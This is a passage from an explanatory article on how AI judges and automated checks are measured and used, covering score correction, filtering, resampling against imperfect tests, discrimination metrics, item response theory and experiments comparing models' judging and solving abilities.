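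The most reliable method in Fiedler's tests was PPI++, which relies less on the judge. It starts with the share of correct answers in a human-graded sample of the solver's answers, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's score on the whole test and its score on that sample. The fraction approaches zero as J does, so a useless judge has almost no influence. In biology, PPI++ ranked the two solvers correctly with both judges, but with Mistral Large as the judge it gave Gemma 3 a lead of 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. PPI++ also requires people to grade a new sample for every solver, which is a serious obstacle on tasks where hardly anyone can tell right answers from wrong ones.

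### Using the judge as a filter

People also use judges to decide which answers to keep. A programmer, for example, might run unit tests on AI-written code and use only the code that passes. The programmer then cares about the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is *p* × TPR / *q*.

| Share of accepted answers that are correct | Strict judge | Lax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strong solver | 98.7% | 84.4% |
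| Weak solver | 95.0% | 57.6% |

For filtering, by contrast, the strict judge makes the two solvers look alike to the user, because nearly every answer it passes is correct. The lax judge leaves them 27 points apart, almost as far as with no filter.

This is because a filter multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR / FPR. For the strict judge that ratio is 19, which takes the weak solver's odds from 1:1 to 19:1. For the lax judge it is only about 1.4. You can't tell from J alone whether a judge will make a good filter. The harsh judge from earlier has the same J as the lax one, but its ratio is 6, and the answers it accepts are correct 96% of the time for the strong solver and 86% for the weak one.

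The judge also rejects some correct answers. If the weak solver gets one attempt per question, it gives a correct answer 50% of the time without a filter and 47.5% of the time with either the strict or the lax one. Iyengar found a larger drop with an AI agent working on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs and feature requests. When the agent had only one attempt, filtering its code changes through an AI judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Filtering may still be worthwhile if a bad change does more harm than no change.

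### Trying again until an answer passes

A rejected answer matters less if the solver can try again. With a perfect check, even a weak solver would eventually succeed on any question it sometimes gets right. *Resampling*, in which a solver keeps producing answers until one passes, therefore looked like a cheap way for weak models to match strong ones.

An imperfect check puts a ceiling on this. Suppose each attempt at a question is independent and correct with probability *p*, the user takes the first answer that passes, and the solver gives up after *N* attempts. Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer as

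(*p* × TPR / *q*) × [1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

The part in square brackets is the chance that anything passes at all, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The other part is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more attempts don't change it. If the weak solver has a 50% chance on every question, its results are:

| Attempts allowed | Correct answers with the strict judge | Correct answers with the lax judge |
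|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 55.8% |
| 4 | 89.1% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 57.6% |

The weak solver needs three tries to beat the strong solver's 80% on a single unfiltered attempt when the judge is strict, but no number of tries is enough when the judge is lax.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on HumanEval and another set of simple programming problems. They used the original unit tests as the filter and the more thorough tests to identify the correct programs. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to an integer, and the program passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

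Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For several of the models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o. This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that the tests catch a larger share of the weaker models' wrong programs, because that share is out of all wrong programs, while the error rate here is out of all passing programs. Suppose a weak solver is right 10% of the time and 3% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong solver is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, 21% of the weak solver's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong solver's. The weak solver's rate is higher because it writes nine times as many wrong programs, even though the tests catch a larger share of them.

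Extra attempts can do harm when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. This is because the solver usually gets easy questions right within a few attempts, so the questions that remain after several rejections are mostly hard ones, on which an answer that passes the check is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of problems are easy, and the solver is right on 87% of its attempts at easy problems and 13% of its attempts at hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one rejection, the chance that the problem is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and after two it drops to 3%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a second attempt is worth making but not a third. In their experiments on HumanEval, they set the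 harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, and the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

They also point out that nobody would have noticed the problem if the original tests had served as both the filter and the benchmark. In the example, if the weak solver gets four attempts and the lax judge both filters them and scores the final answers, the solver scores 99.9%, although only 57.5% of those answers are correct. The strong solver scores 99.99%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes the two.

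*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the check directly, using 28 competitive programming problems that Qwen3-8B solved only some of the time. It compared having no check, checks that rejected about 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs, and the benchmark's own tests. Extra attempts helped resampling mainly when the check was strong. The theoretical analysis in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise relates a sampling method's shortfall to the check's error rates and to how well the solver's attempts cover the good answers.

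Yoshiyama and colleagues also propose a way to improve the solver without checking its answers to the target problem. One copy of the model invents related practice problems and writes a program for each, which produces the expected outputs when run. A second copy then trains on these problems. This raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points, but made almost no difference on problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time. The method can make a solver more consistent, but so far it has mainly helped with problems the solver could already solve some of the time.

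Adding more judges may not help much either, because they may all make the same mistakes. Iyengar studied the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such choices raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. That leaves J almost unchanged, so the vote would hardly improve the judges' scoring.

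A vote raises the ceiling on resampling only if it raises the ratio of TPR to FPR. In the MATH-500 data the ratio fell, because FPR grew by 5.2% and TPR by 2.6%. The vote helped on GPQA, the larger set of science questions from which GPQA Diamond comes. It cut the acceptance of wrong answers there by a quarter, and with 64 attempts per question it raised the share of correct final answers by 4.8 points.

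### When to pay for a better check

A user often has a cheap check and an expensive one, such as an AI judge and a human expert. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study when the expensive check is worth using. In their set-up, the cheap check gives each answer a score *w* between 0 and 1. They first assume that the score is *calibrated*, meaning that if a group of answers each score 0.7, 70% of them are correct. The user can accept the answer, reject it, or use the expensive check and follow its verdict.

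Suppose the expensive check costs 1 unit, accepting a wrong answer costs 10, and rejecting a correct one costs 4. Accepting then has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − *w*), and rejecting has an expected cost of 4 × *w*. The user minimizes expected cost by accepting when *w* is above 0.90, rejecting when it is below 0.25, and running the expensive check in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy always has this form, with two thresholds that depend on the costs. If the costs of mistakes are low enough, the thresholds meet and the user never runs the expensive check.

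The same rule shows how much extra work a lax check creates. After the strict judge's verdict, the chance that an answer is correct is at least 95% if the judge accepted it and at most 17% if the judge rejected it, whichever of the two solvers wrote it. A user with the costs above would never pay for the expensive check. The lax judge's verdicts are much less decisive:

| Answer and verdict | Chance it is correct | Cheapest choice |
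|---|---|---|
| Strong solver, accepted | 84% | Pay for the check |
| Strong solver, rejected | 40% | Pay for the check |
| Weak solver, accepted | 58% | Pay for the check |
| Weak solver, rejected | 14% | Reject |

The user would have to check all of the strong solver's answers and 82.5% of the weak solver's, so the lax judge saves almost no work.

To be useful, a low-effort check has to be sharp as well as calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues use *sharpness* to mean that the scores are close to 0 or 1 much of the time. A check that scored all the weak solver's answers 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would never help the user decide which ones to accept.

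Real scores are often badly calibrated, so the paper also gives an algorithm that doesn't assume calibration. The user sets limits on the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of correct answers rejected without an expert check, and the algorithm adjusts the two thresholds as expert verdicts come in. It also sends a small random sample of the confident cases to the expert, because otherwise it couldn't detect wrong answers that the quick check had confidently accepted. The paper proves that, for any questions, solver and quick check, both error rates stay within their limits, apart from a margin for finite samples. However, it measures these rates against the expert's verdicts, which it treats as always right, so they don't include the expert's own mistakes.

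## How discrimination is measured

Anyone choosing a judge or correcting its scores needs to know how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, but it can mislead. If 80% of the answers in a test set are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 80%. A judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 has the same accuracy, but only the second judge's verdicts help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

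### Summarising a judge in one number

*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it gives the first judge 0.5 and the second 0.8. Three other measures are common:

- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the TPR and *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct.
- *Macro-F1* averages that score with the equivalent score for rejecting wrong answers.
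- *Cohen's kappa* is the judge's agreement with the gold labels (verdicts that the evaluator trusts as correct) beyond what chance would produce, divided by the most it could have been.

Here are the scores on these measures for the judge that accepts everything, and for the informative judge on three test sets with different shares of correct answers.

| Measure | Accepts everything (80% correct) | Informative judge (50% correct) | Informative judge (80% correct) | Informative judge (95% correct) |
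|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

On the set that is 80% correct, the worthless judge gets a higher F1 than the informative one, because F1 ignores the wrong answers that a judge rightly rejects. Macro-F1 and kappa show that this judge is worthless, but the informative judge's scores on both fall when wrong answers become rare, even though the judge hasn't changed. Kappas from different test sets therefore can't be compared directly.

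*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by their balanced accuracy. In one example, two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses, while judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75) and preserves more of the true gap between two models. In the paper's simulations, the judge chosen by balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

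Balanced accuracy doesn't account for the noise that false alarms add. If one model breaks the policy in 2% of its responses and another in 5%, detecting the difference takes about 6,400 graded responses per model with judge A and about 6,100 with judge B. Balanced accuracy also gives missed violations and false alarms equal weight, though one is often more serious than the other.

When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, an evaluator can try every possible pass mark. Plotting the TPR against the FPR at each one gives the *ROC curve*. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means the scores rank answers no better than chance, and 1 means they separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. The area doesn't show whether the pass mark in use is sensible.

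*Pairwise accuracy* is how often a judge prefers the right answer when shown a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The comparison doesn't use a pass mark, so a judge can do well on pairs and still accept most wrong answers when it sees them alone.

Many papers report how often a judge agrees with human graders. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) tested 13 judges, including two simple text-matching rules, on grading nine models' answers to trivia questions against reference answers. Human graders agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so there was little room for honest disagreement. Some judges that agreed with people on over 90% of a model's answers still gave that model a score more than 10 points from the human one. Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, separated the judges much more clearly than raw agreement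 did. Llama 3 8B, for example, had over 80% agreement but a π of only 0.59.

### Separating leniency from discrimination

A judge may accept wrong answers because it can't recognise them or because it gives every answer the benefit of the doubt. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, tries to separate these causes. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of quality and that the judge accepts any answer whose impression is above some threshold. The impressions of wrong answers form one bell curve and those of right answers form another, further up the scale. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

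*d*′ = *z*(TPR) − *z*(FPR),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Take a judge with *d*′ = 2. A threshold halfway between the centres gives a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16. If the judge lowers its threshold to the centre of the wrong answers, the rates become 0.98 and 0.50. Balanced accuracy drops from 0.84 to 0.74, although the judge can tell right from wrong exactly as well as before. The ROC area stays at 0.92.

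A judge with a low *d*′ needs more skill or better evidence, but a judge with a badly set threshold may only need new instructions or a different pass mark.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this theory to study how a solver's account of its own checking affects AI judges. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. When a recommendation broke a requirement, the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the violation. Some recommendations came with no account of the solver's process, and others came with increasingly detailed claims that it had checked everything.

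When the reviews didn't name the restaurants they described, going from no account to the most detailed one raised the share of correct recommendations that the judges rejected from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, but *d*′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7, so the paper attributes the whole drop to a stricter threshold. That conclusion rests on very few errors, and a few errors can change *d*′ substantially when almost every verdict on one kind of answer is right. The judges missed four of the 285 bad recommendations (about 1.4%) without an account, and none with the most detailed one. If they had kept missing 1.4%, *d*′ would have fallen to about 1.9.

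Changing the threshold alone can be hard. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, works like a threshold. Across 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature shifted the threshold but also improved discrimination.

Leniency can also be modeled in more than one way. Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge determines the right verdict with probability *P*<sub>c</sub> and otherwise guesses, accepting with probability *P*<sub>+</sub>. Under this model *P*<sub>c</sub> equals J, so J doesn't change with leniency but *d*′ does. They estimate that Llama 2 70B and JudgeLM-7B had nearly the same *P*<sub>c</sub>, 0.66 and 0.68, but that when guessing, Llama accepted 99% of the time and JudgeLM 19%. A single pair of error rates can't show which model of leniency is right, so an evaluator needs the rates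 at several thresholds.

### Tests that need few labels

Expert labels are expensive for hard tasks, and sometimes nobody can provide them. Evaluators can avoid much of that cost by constructing answers whose quality they already know.

One way to measure discrimination is to plant errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers from checklists of ten statements, leaving some out and often putting a similar-sounding sentence in their place. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which statements each answer contained. It credited 10.4% of the missing statements and overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the test also showed which lines to rewrite. But as with the olympiad proofs, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In the restaurant experiment,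 for example, the evidence against every bad recommendation was in plain view, so the results are weak evidence about hidden errors.

A cruder test uses dummy answers. For every trivia question, Thakur and colleagues had their judges grade "Yes", "Sure", the question repeated back, and an exact copy of a reference answer. Llama 2 70B accepted many of the dummy answers, though it agreed fairly well with people on real ones. Some judges rejected the copied reference answer. Such a test can expose a bad judge, but a judge that passes may still accept a plausible mistake.

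Another test shows the judge two identical answers, where any preference must be an error. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports no false preferences on 102 tasks with two judges and two sets of instructions. When the same judges had to choose between a better and a worse answer, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better one 82% of the time with neutral instructions but only 59% of the time with strict ones. A judge that called every pair a tie would pass the identical-answer test, so the test is useful only alongside pairs with a known winner.

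Swapping the order of two answers shows whether the judge is responding to their position. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of pairs after a swap, and the stronger MiniMax models on 12% to 15%. Usami and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements, showing it each pair in both orders. For 58 pairs, it chose the same position both times, although it had called every pair of identical (non-blank) answers a tie.

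The judge's instructions can vary too. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) add typing errors or line breaks to the instructions, or replace words with synonyms, and check whether the judge still measures quality in the same way. This requires no labels. Low consistency is good evidence of a problem, but high consistency is weak evidence of skill because a judge that accepts everything is also perfectly consistent.

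### From judges to evaluations

Benchmark discrimination needs its own measures because a judge that agrees poorly with humans can still support a useful ranking. Thakur and colleagues tested a text-matching rule that accepts any answer containing a reference answer word for word. Its π was only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking, because its errors affected the models in similar ways.

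The simplest measure of discrimination is the *item-total correlation*, the correlation across solvers between success on one question (an "item") and total score. On a good question, the solvers who succeed are mostly the strong ones. A negative correlation means weaker solvers do better on the question than stronger ones, which is often a sign of a faulty question or faulty grading. Because the total includes the question itself, some researchers exclude that question from the total and report the *item-rest correlation*.

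*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) searched nine benchmarks for suspicious questions using a related measure, the average correlation between success on one question and success on each of the others. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and found that up to 84% had real flaws. One arithmetic problem was sound but looked bad because the automatic grader rejected "$7.00" when the answer was $7.

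### The item response model

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, estimates the solvers' abilities and the questions' properties together. The two-parameter model gives the probability that a solver answers correctly as

σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Here θ is the solver's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and *a* controls how quickly the chance of success changes with ability. For example, if *b* = 0 and *a* = 2, a strong solver at θ = 1 has an 88% chance of success and a weak one at θ = −1 has a 12% chance. If *a* is 0.5 instead, their chances are 62% and 38%.

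*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Within each benchmark, the most discriminating questions had about ten times the discrimination of the least. Keeping only the top questions is risky because some seem highly discriminating by chance. The paper split the AI models into two groups and used one group to choose the 25 most discriminating questions. In the other group, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on the benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

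The model also assumes that a solver with higher ability has a better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this by letting some solvers do unusually well or badly on particular questions. A question's *a* also depends on which solvers are in the data. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the college mathematics questions in the benchmark MMLU had some of the lowest discrimination, perhaps only because they were too hard for most of the models tested.

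An imperfect judge changes the curve. If the judge has the same two error rates for every solver, the chance that it accepts a solver's answer is

FPR + J × σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

The curve now starts at the FPR instead of zero, levels off at the TPR instead of one, and is J times as steep at every point. On the question with *a* = 2, the lax judge from earlier (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.70) accepts the strong solver's answers 92% of the time and the weak solver's 73% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 76 points to 19. Someone who fitted the two-parameter model to these verdicts would conclude that the question was easy and barely distinguished the solvers.

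Adding parameters for the floor and the ceiling helps. The four-parameter model in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) has exactly the form of the distorted curve, and the paper uses low ceilings to find questions with wrong reference answers. But the cause of a floor or ceiling can't be determined from the fitted values. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a floor to represent lucky guesses, and a lax judge can produce the same pattern of verdicts. If the judge is more lenient with weak solvers, the curve may be even flatter or slope downwards.

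Researchers also fit such models to judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses ratings from 17 AI judges to separate each judge's severity from the quality of the summaries it grades. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates each judge's discrimination and its tendency to favour one candidate. These estimates reflect the panel's shared preference, so a judge that rightly disagrees with a mistaken panel will look unreliable.

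### Rankings from comparisons

When judges compare answers instead of marking them right or wrong, evaluators often use the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each solver has a strength *s*, and solver A beats solver B with probability σ(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>). If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A has a 73% chance of winning a comparison. The evaluator chooses the strengths that best fit all the results, so two solvers can be ranked even if their answers were never compared directly.

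Judge errors shrink the gaps here too. If the judge reverses 20% of results at random, the 73% win rate falls to 64%, and the estimated lead drops from 1 to 0.57. Consistent biases do more damage. A judge that prefers long answers will rank long-winded solvers higher, however many comparisons it makes.

Evaluators can test whether a ranking separates the solvers by resampling the comparisons many times, refitting the ranking model each time and calculating a confidence interval for each solver. *Separability* is the share of solver pairs whose intervals don't overlap. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports a separability of 100% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and 80% for Arena-Hard v0.1 and 73% for AlpacaEval 2.0, which both use AI judges. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) shows why a correlation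 between rankings isn't enough. The MT-Bench benchmark's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's, but MT-Bench scored only 22.6% on a measure of agreement that takes the confidence intervals into account.

Separability measures precision, so a biased judge can produce a wrong ranking with high separability. A *known-groups test* can catch this. The evaluator includes solvers whose order is already known, such as a model and a deliberately weakened copy, and checks that the better one scores higher. In the comparison by Fiedler described earlier, Mistral Large ranked two models in the wrong order on biology questions, which is the kind of failure this test can detect. A pass is less informative if the gap between the solvers is large, because even a poor judge can usually detect a large gap.

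### When reliability coefficients mislead

Test designers have long used *reliability coefficients* to check whether a test measures something consistently. Several can be computed from a single set of verdicts without gold labels, which makes them attractive for evaluating AI judges. In September 2026, Zhu argued that three of these coefficients reflect the answers and the checklist at least as much as the judge.

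The first is KR-20. For a checklist of *K* items it equals

*K*/(*K* − 1) × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total scores)].

KR-20 is high when the same answers tend to satisfy many items, which spreads out the total scores. On the 180 science answers for which Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the gold verdicts, which contain no errors. The 0.522 therefore can't be read as the judge's reliability, because a perfect judge would score 0.523.

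A judge's errors can raise KR-20. Independent errors add noise and lower it, but if a judge wrongly credits one answer with several statements, that answer's total rises as if it were better. Suppose each answer has an independent 50% chance of containing each of ten statements. With a perfect judge, KR-20 is about zero. Now suppose the judge credits a random half of the answers with all ten statements. KR-20 rises to 0.83, even though the judge accepts half of all the missing statements as present. If it accepted the same share of missing statements independently, KR-20 would stay near zero.

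This happened on a smaller scale in Zhu's data. Independent errors at Claude's rates would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average, but Claude's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it to 0.522. The choice of answers had a much larger effect. In simulations that held the judge's overall error rate at 4.72%, making the answers more varied in quality raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

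With a pass mark of five statements, Claude's pass-or-fail decisions matched the gold ones 92.8% of the time. The other two coefficients look like measures of this accuracy, but they are calculated differently. The *dependability index*, which was 0.60, is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. *Livingston–Lewis accuracy* was 0.81 for Claude and only 0.78 for the perfect verdicts. It estimates how well the result reflects a larger pool of possible checklist items, so it counts chance in the selection of items as error.

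Zhu also criticises Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Their coefficient divides the variance in estimated quality by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the error variance is 0.25, reliability is 0.8 when the quality variance is 1, but only 0.5 when the answers are more alike and the quality variance is 0.25, so the same judge would pass on the first set of answers and fail on the second. Choi and colleagues also vary the judge's prompt, and Zhu accepts that this can show something about the judge itself, but whether the judge meets a fixed cut-off still depends on the answers.

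Zhu's experiment used one judge and usable answers to only 13 questions, so its exact figures may not carry over to other settings, but the argument follows from the formulas. As a safeguard, evaluators with gold labels can also calculate each coefficient on the gold verdicts. If the two values are close, the coefficient provides little information about the judge.

### Choosing a measure

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires gold labels, and measuring the properties of questions requires results from many solvers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is hard to arrange for a new and expensive test. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and could not use a standard method for checking whether the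 subject areas measure different abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, avoids the need for many models by rating what each question demands and comparing those ratings with one model's results.

Consistency tests need repeated runs. Running the same prompt again measures only the randomness in the model's output, so an evaluator who wants to know the effect of wording has to reword the instructions between runs. Three versions may be too few. In Zhu's simulations of a study with three versions, the dependability coefficient averaged 0.87 but ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the middle 90% of simulations.

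| Question | Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the judge accept wrong answers or reject right ones? | FPR and TPR | Gold labels |
| Which judge best separates right from wrong at its current pass mark? | Balanced accuracy | Gold labels |
| Is the judge too lenient, or unable to tell the difference? | *d*′ and the threshold | Gold labels and enough errors of both kinds |
| Could a different pass mark help? | ROC curve | Gold labels and numerical scores |
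| Do order or wording affect the verdicts? | Share of verdicts that change | Repeated runs with swaps or rewording |
| Which questions separate strong solvers from weak ones? | Item-total correlation or the parameter *a* | Many varied solvers |
| Which solvers can the evaluation tell apart? | Bradley–Terry strengths with confidence intervals | Many comparisons |
| Does the evaluation put solvers in the right order? | Known-groups test | Solvers whose order is already known |
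| Do the checklist items rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | One set of verdicts, preferably gold |

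## Experiments with AI judges working alone

To measure how often an AI judge accepts wrong answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. They usually take questions that have an answer key, let models answer them, and hide the key from the judge. The judge then has no more information than it would for an unsolved question, but the researchers can count its mistakes. Most keys contain only a final answer, so a bad argument that happens to reach it counts as correct. *Hard2Verify* avoids this by labelling every step of AI-written solutions to recent open-ended mathematics problems, but the labelling took more than 500 hours of human work. It tested 29 judges, and with a few exceptions the open models did worse than the closed ones.

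### Hard problems and strong solvers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models act as both solvers and judges. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the other was GPT-4o. The 12 benchmarks contained 4,444 questions on mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered every question 64 times, and the researchers measured how easy a question was by the share of all answers to it that were correct. Each judge then saw eight of every solver's answers to each question, half of them wrong where possible, and wrote out its reasoning before accepting or rejecting each one.

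Judges rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues noticed that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a judge whose own solution is wrong may reject a correct answer. They had a language model look for such mistakes, and it found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. These mistakes are an important cause, but most of the wrongful rejections must have another cause.

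The solver's skill mainly affected how often judges rejected wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covers only problems on which every solver gave at least one wrong answer, so the strong solver's errors don't simply come from harder problems. Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, which a judge can notice without knowing the answer. Strong solvers are more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. Faulty answer keys may contribute a little, since a strong solver is more likely to give a correct answer that the key marks wrong. But such faults would have to be very common to explain a drop of 51 percentage points. Iyengar's results with unit tests, described earlier, show the same pattern.

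Averaged over all problems, better solvers were also better judges, and the relationship was close to a straight line. But its shape depended on the difficulty of the problems:

| Share of all attempts that succeed | How balanced accuracy changes as the judge's own solving improves |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Hardly at all, though in mathematics it rises at first and then levels off around 0.65 |
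| 40–50% (medium) | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rises steadily until the judge solves about 90% of the problems, then rises sharply |

(The paper's introduction reverses the easy and hard cases, but its detailed results match the table.) On hard ordinary-language reasoning problems, the judges did worse than chance. Choosing a better solver as the judge therefore helped least on the hard problems, where help was most needed. However, "hard" here means hard for these 15 models, and a model that could solve most of these problems might judge them much better.

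Judges catch more of a weak solver's mistakes than of a strong solver's, so filtering can narrow the gap between them. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points ahead of the smaller Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap between the accepted answers was 2.5 points, a reduction of about three quarters. This is a favourable case, since over whole subject areas filtering mostly closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver.

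Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a filter. The two models did about equally well on the easiest problems, the hardest problems and answers from strong solvers. Using the smaller model could save money in these cases, but neither filter helped much. Even GPT-4o raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points.

### Must a judge be able to solve the problem?

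If judges check answers by solving the problem, they should do badly on problems they can't solve. Krumdick and colleagues reported this in *No Free Labels* (2025). In Zhou and colleagues' summary, a judge's performance depends significantly on whether it can answer the question itself.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined, question by question, how a model's ability to answer a question relates to its ability to judge answers to it. Eleven models judged answers from three mostly weaker models on 21 tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, Llama 3.1 405B's judgments had an F1 of 89% on questions it could answer and 33% on questions it couldn't.

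But as shown earlier, even a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 89% when 80% of the answers are correct, and 33% when only 20% are. The solvers were probably right much more often on questions that the judge could also answer, so F1 could differ this much even if the judge were no better at judging answers to those questions. The judges in this experiment did lean towards accepting. On average, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct, depending on the judge.

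Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it while holding constant whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. They conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to solve.

That conclusion seems too strong, because two yes-or-no outcomes can have a low correlation even when error rates differ greatly. Suppose a judge can solve half the questions, and gives the right verdict on 90% of those and 70% of the rest. The correlation is only 0.25, but the judge makes three times as many mistakes on the questions it can't solve. On MMLU-Pro the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, so being able to solve a question may have helped the judges quite a lot.

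Solving a question correctly was also far from sufficient for judging answers to it. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% on wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had solved correctly. A judge can solve a question and still accept a wrong answer that comes with a plausible argument.

One remedy is to make the judge solve the question first and then compare the two answers. This raised the average correlation by about 0.35, as expected, because the verdict then depends directly on the judge's own solution. More usefully, it improved verdicts on MMLU-Pro for judges that could answer more than half the questions. It worsened the verdicts of weaker judges, presumably because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones.

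### Is judging less accurate than solving?

In some experiments, models were worse at judging solutions than at solving problems. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, reports this for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they often missed a small error in an otherwise correct solution. Giving them explicit criteria improved their accuracy.

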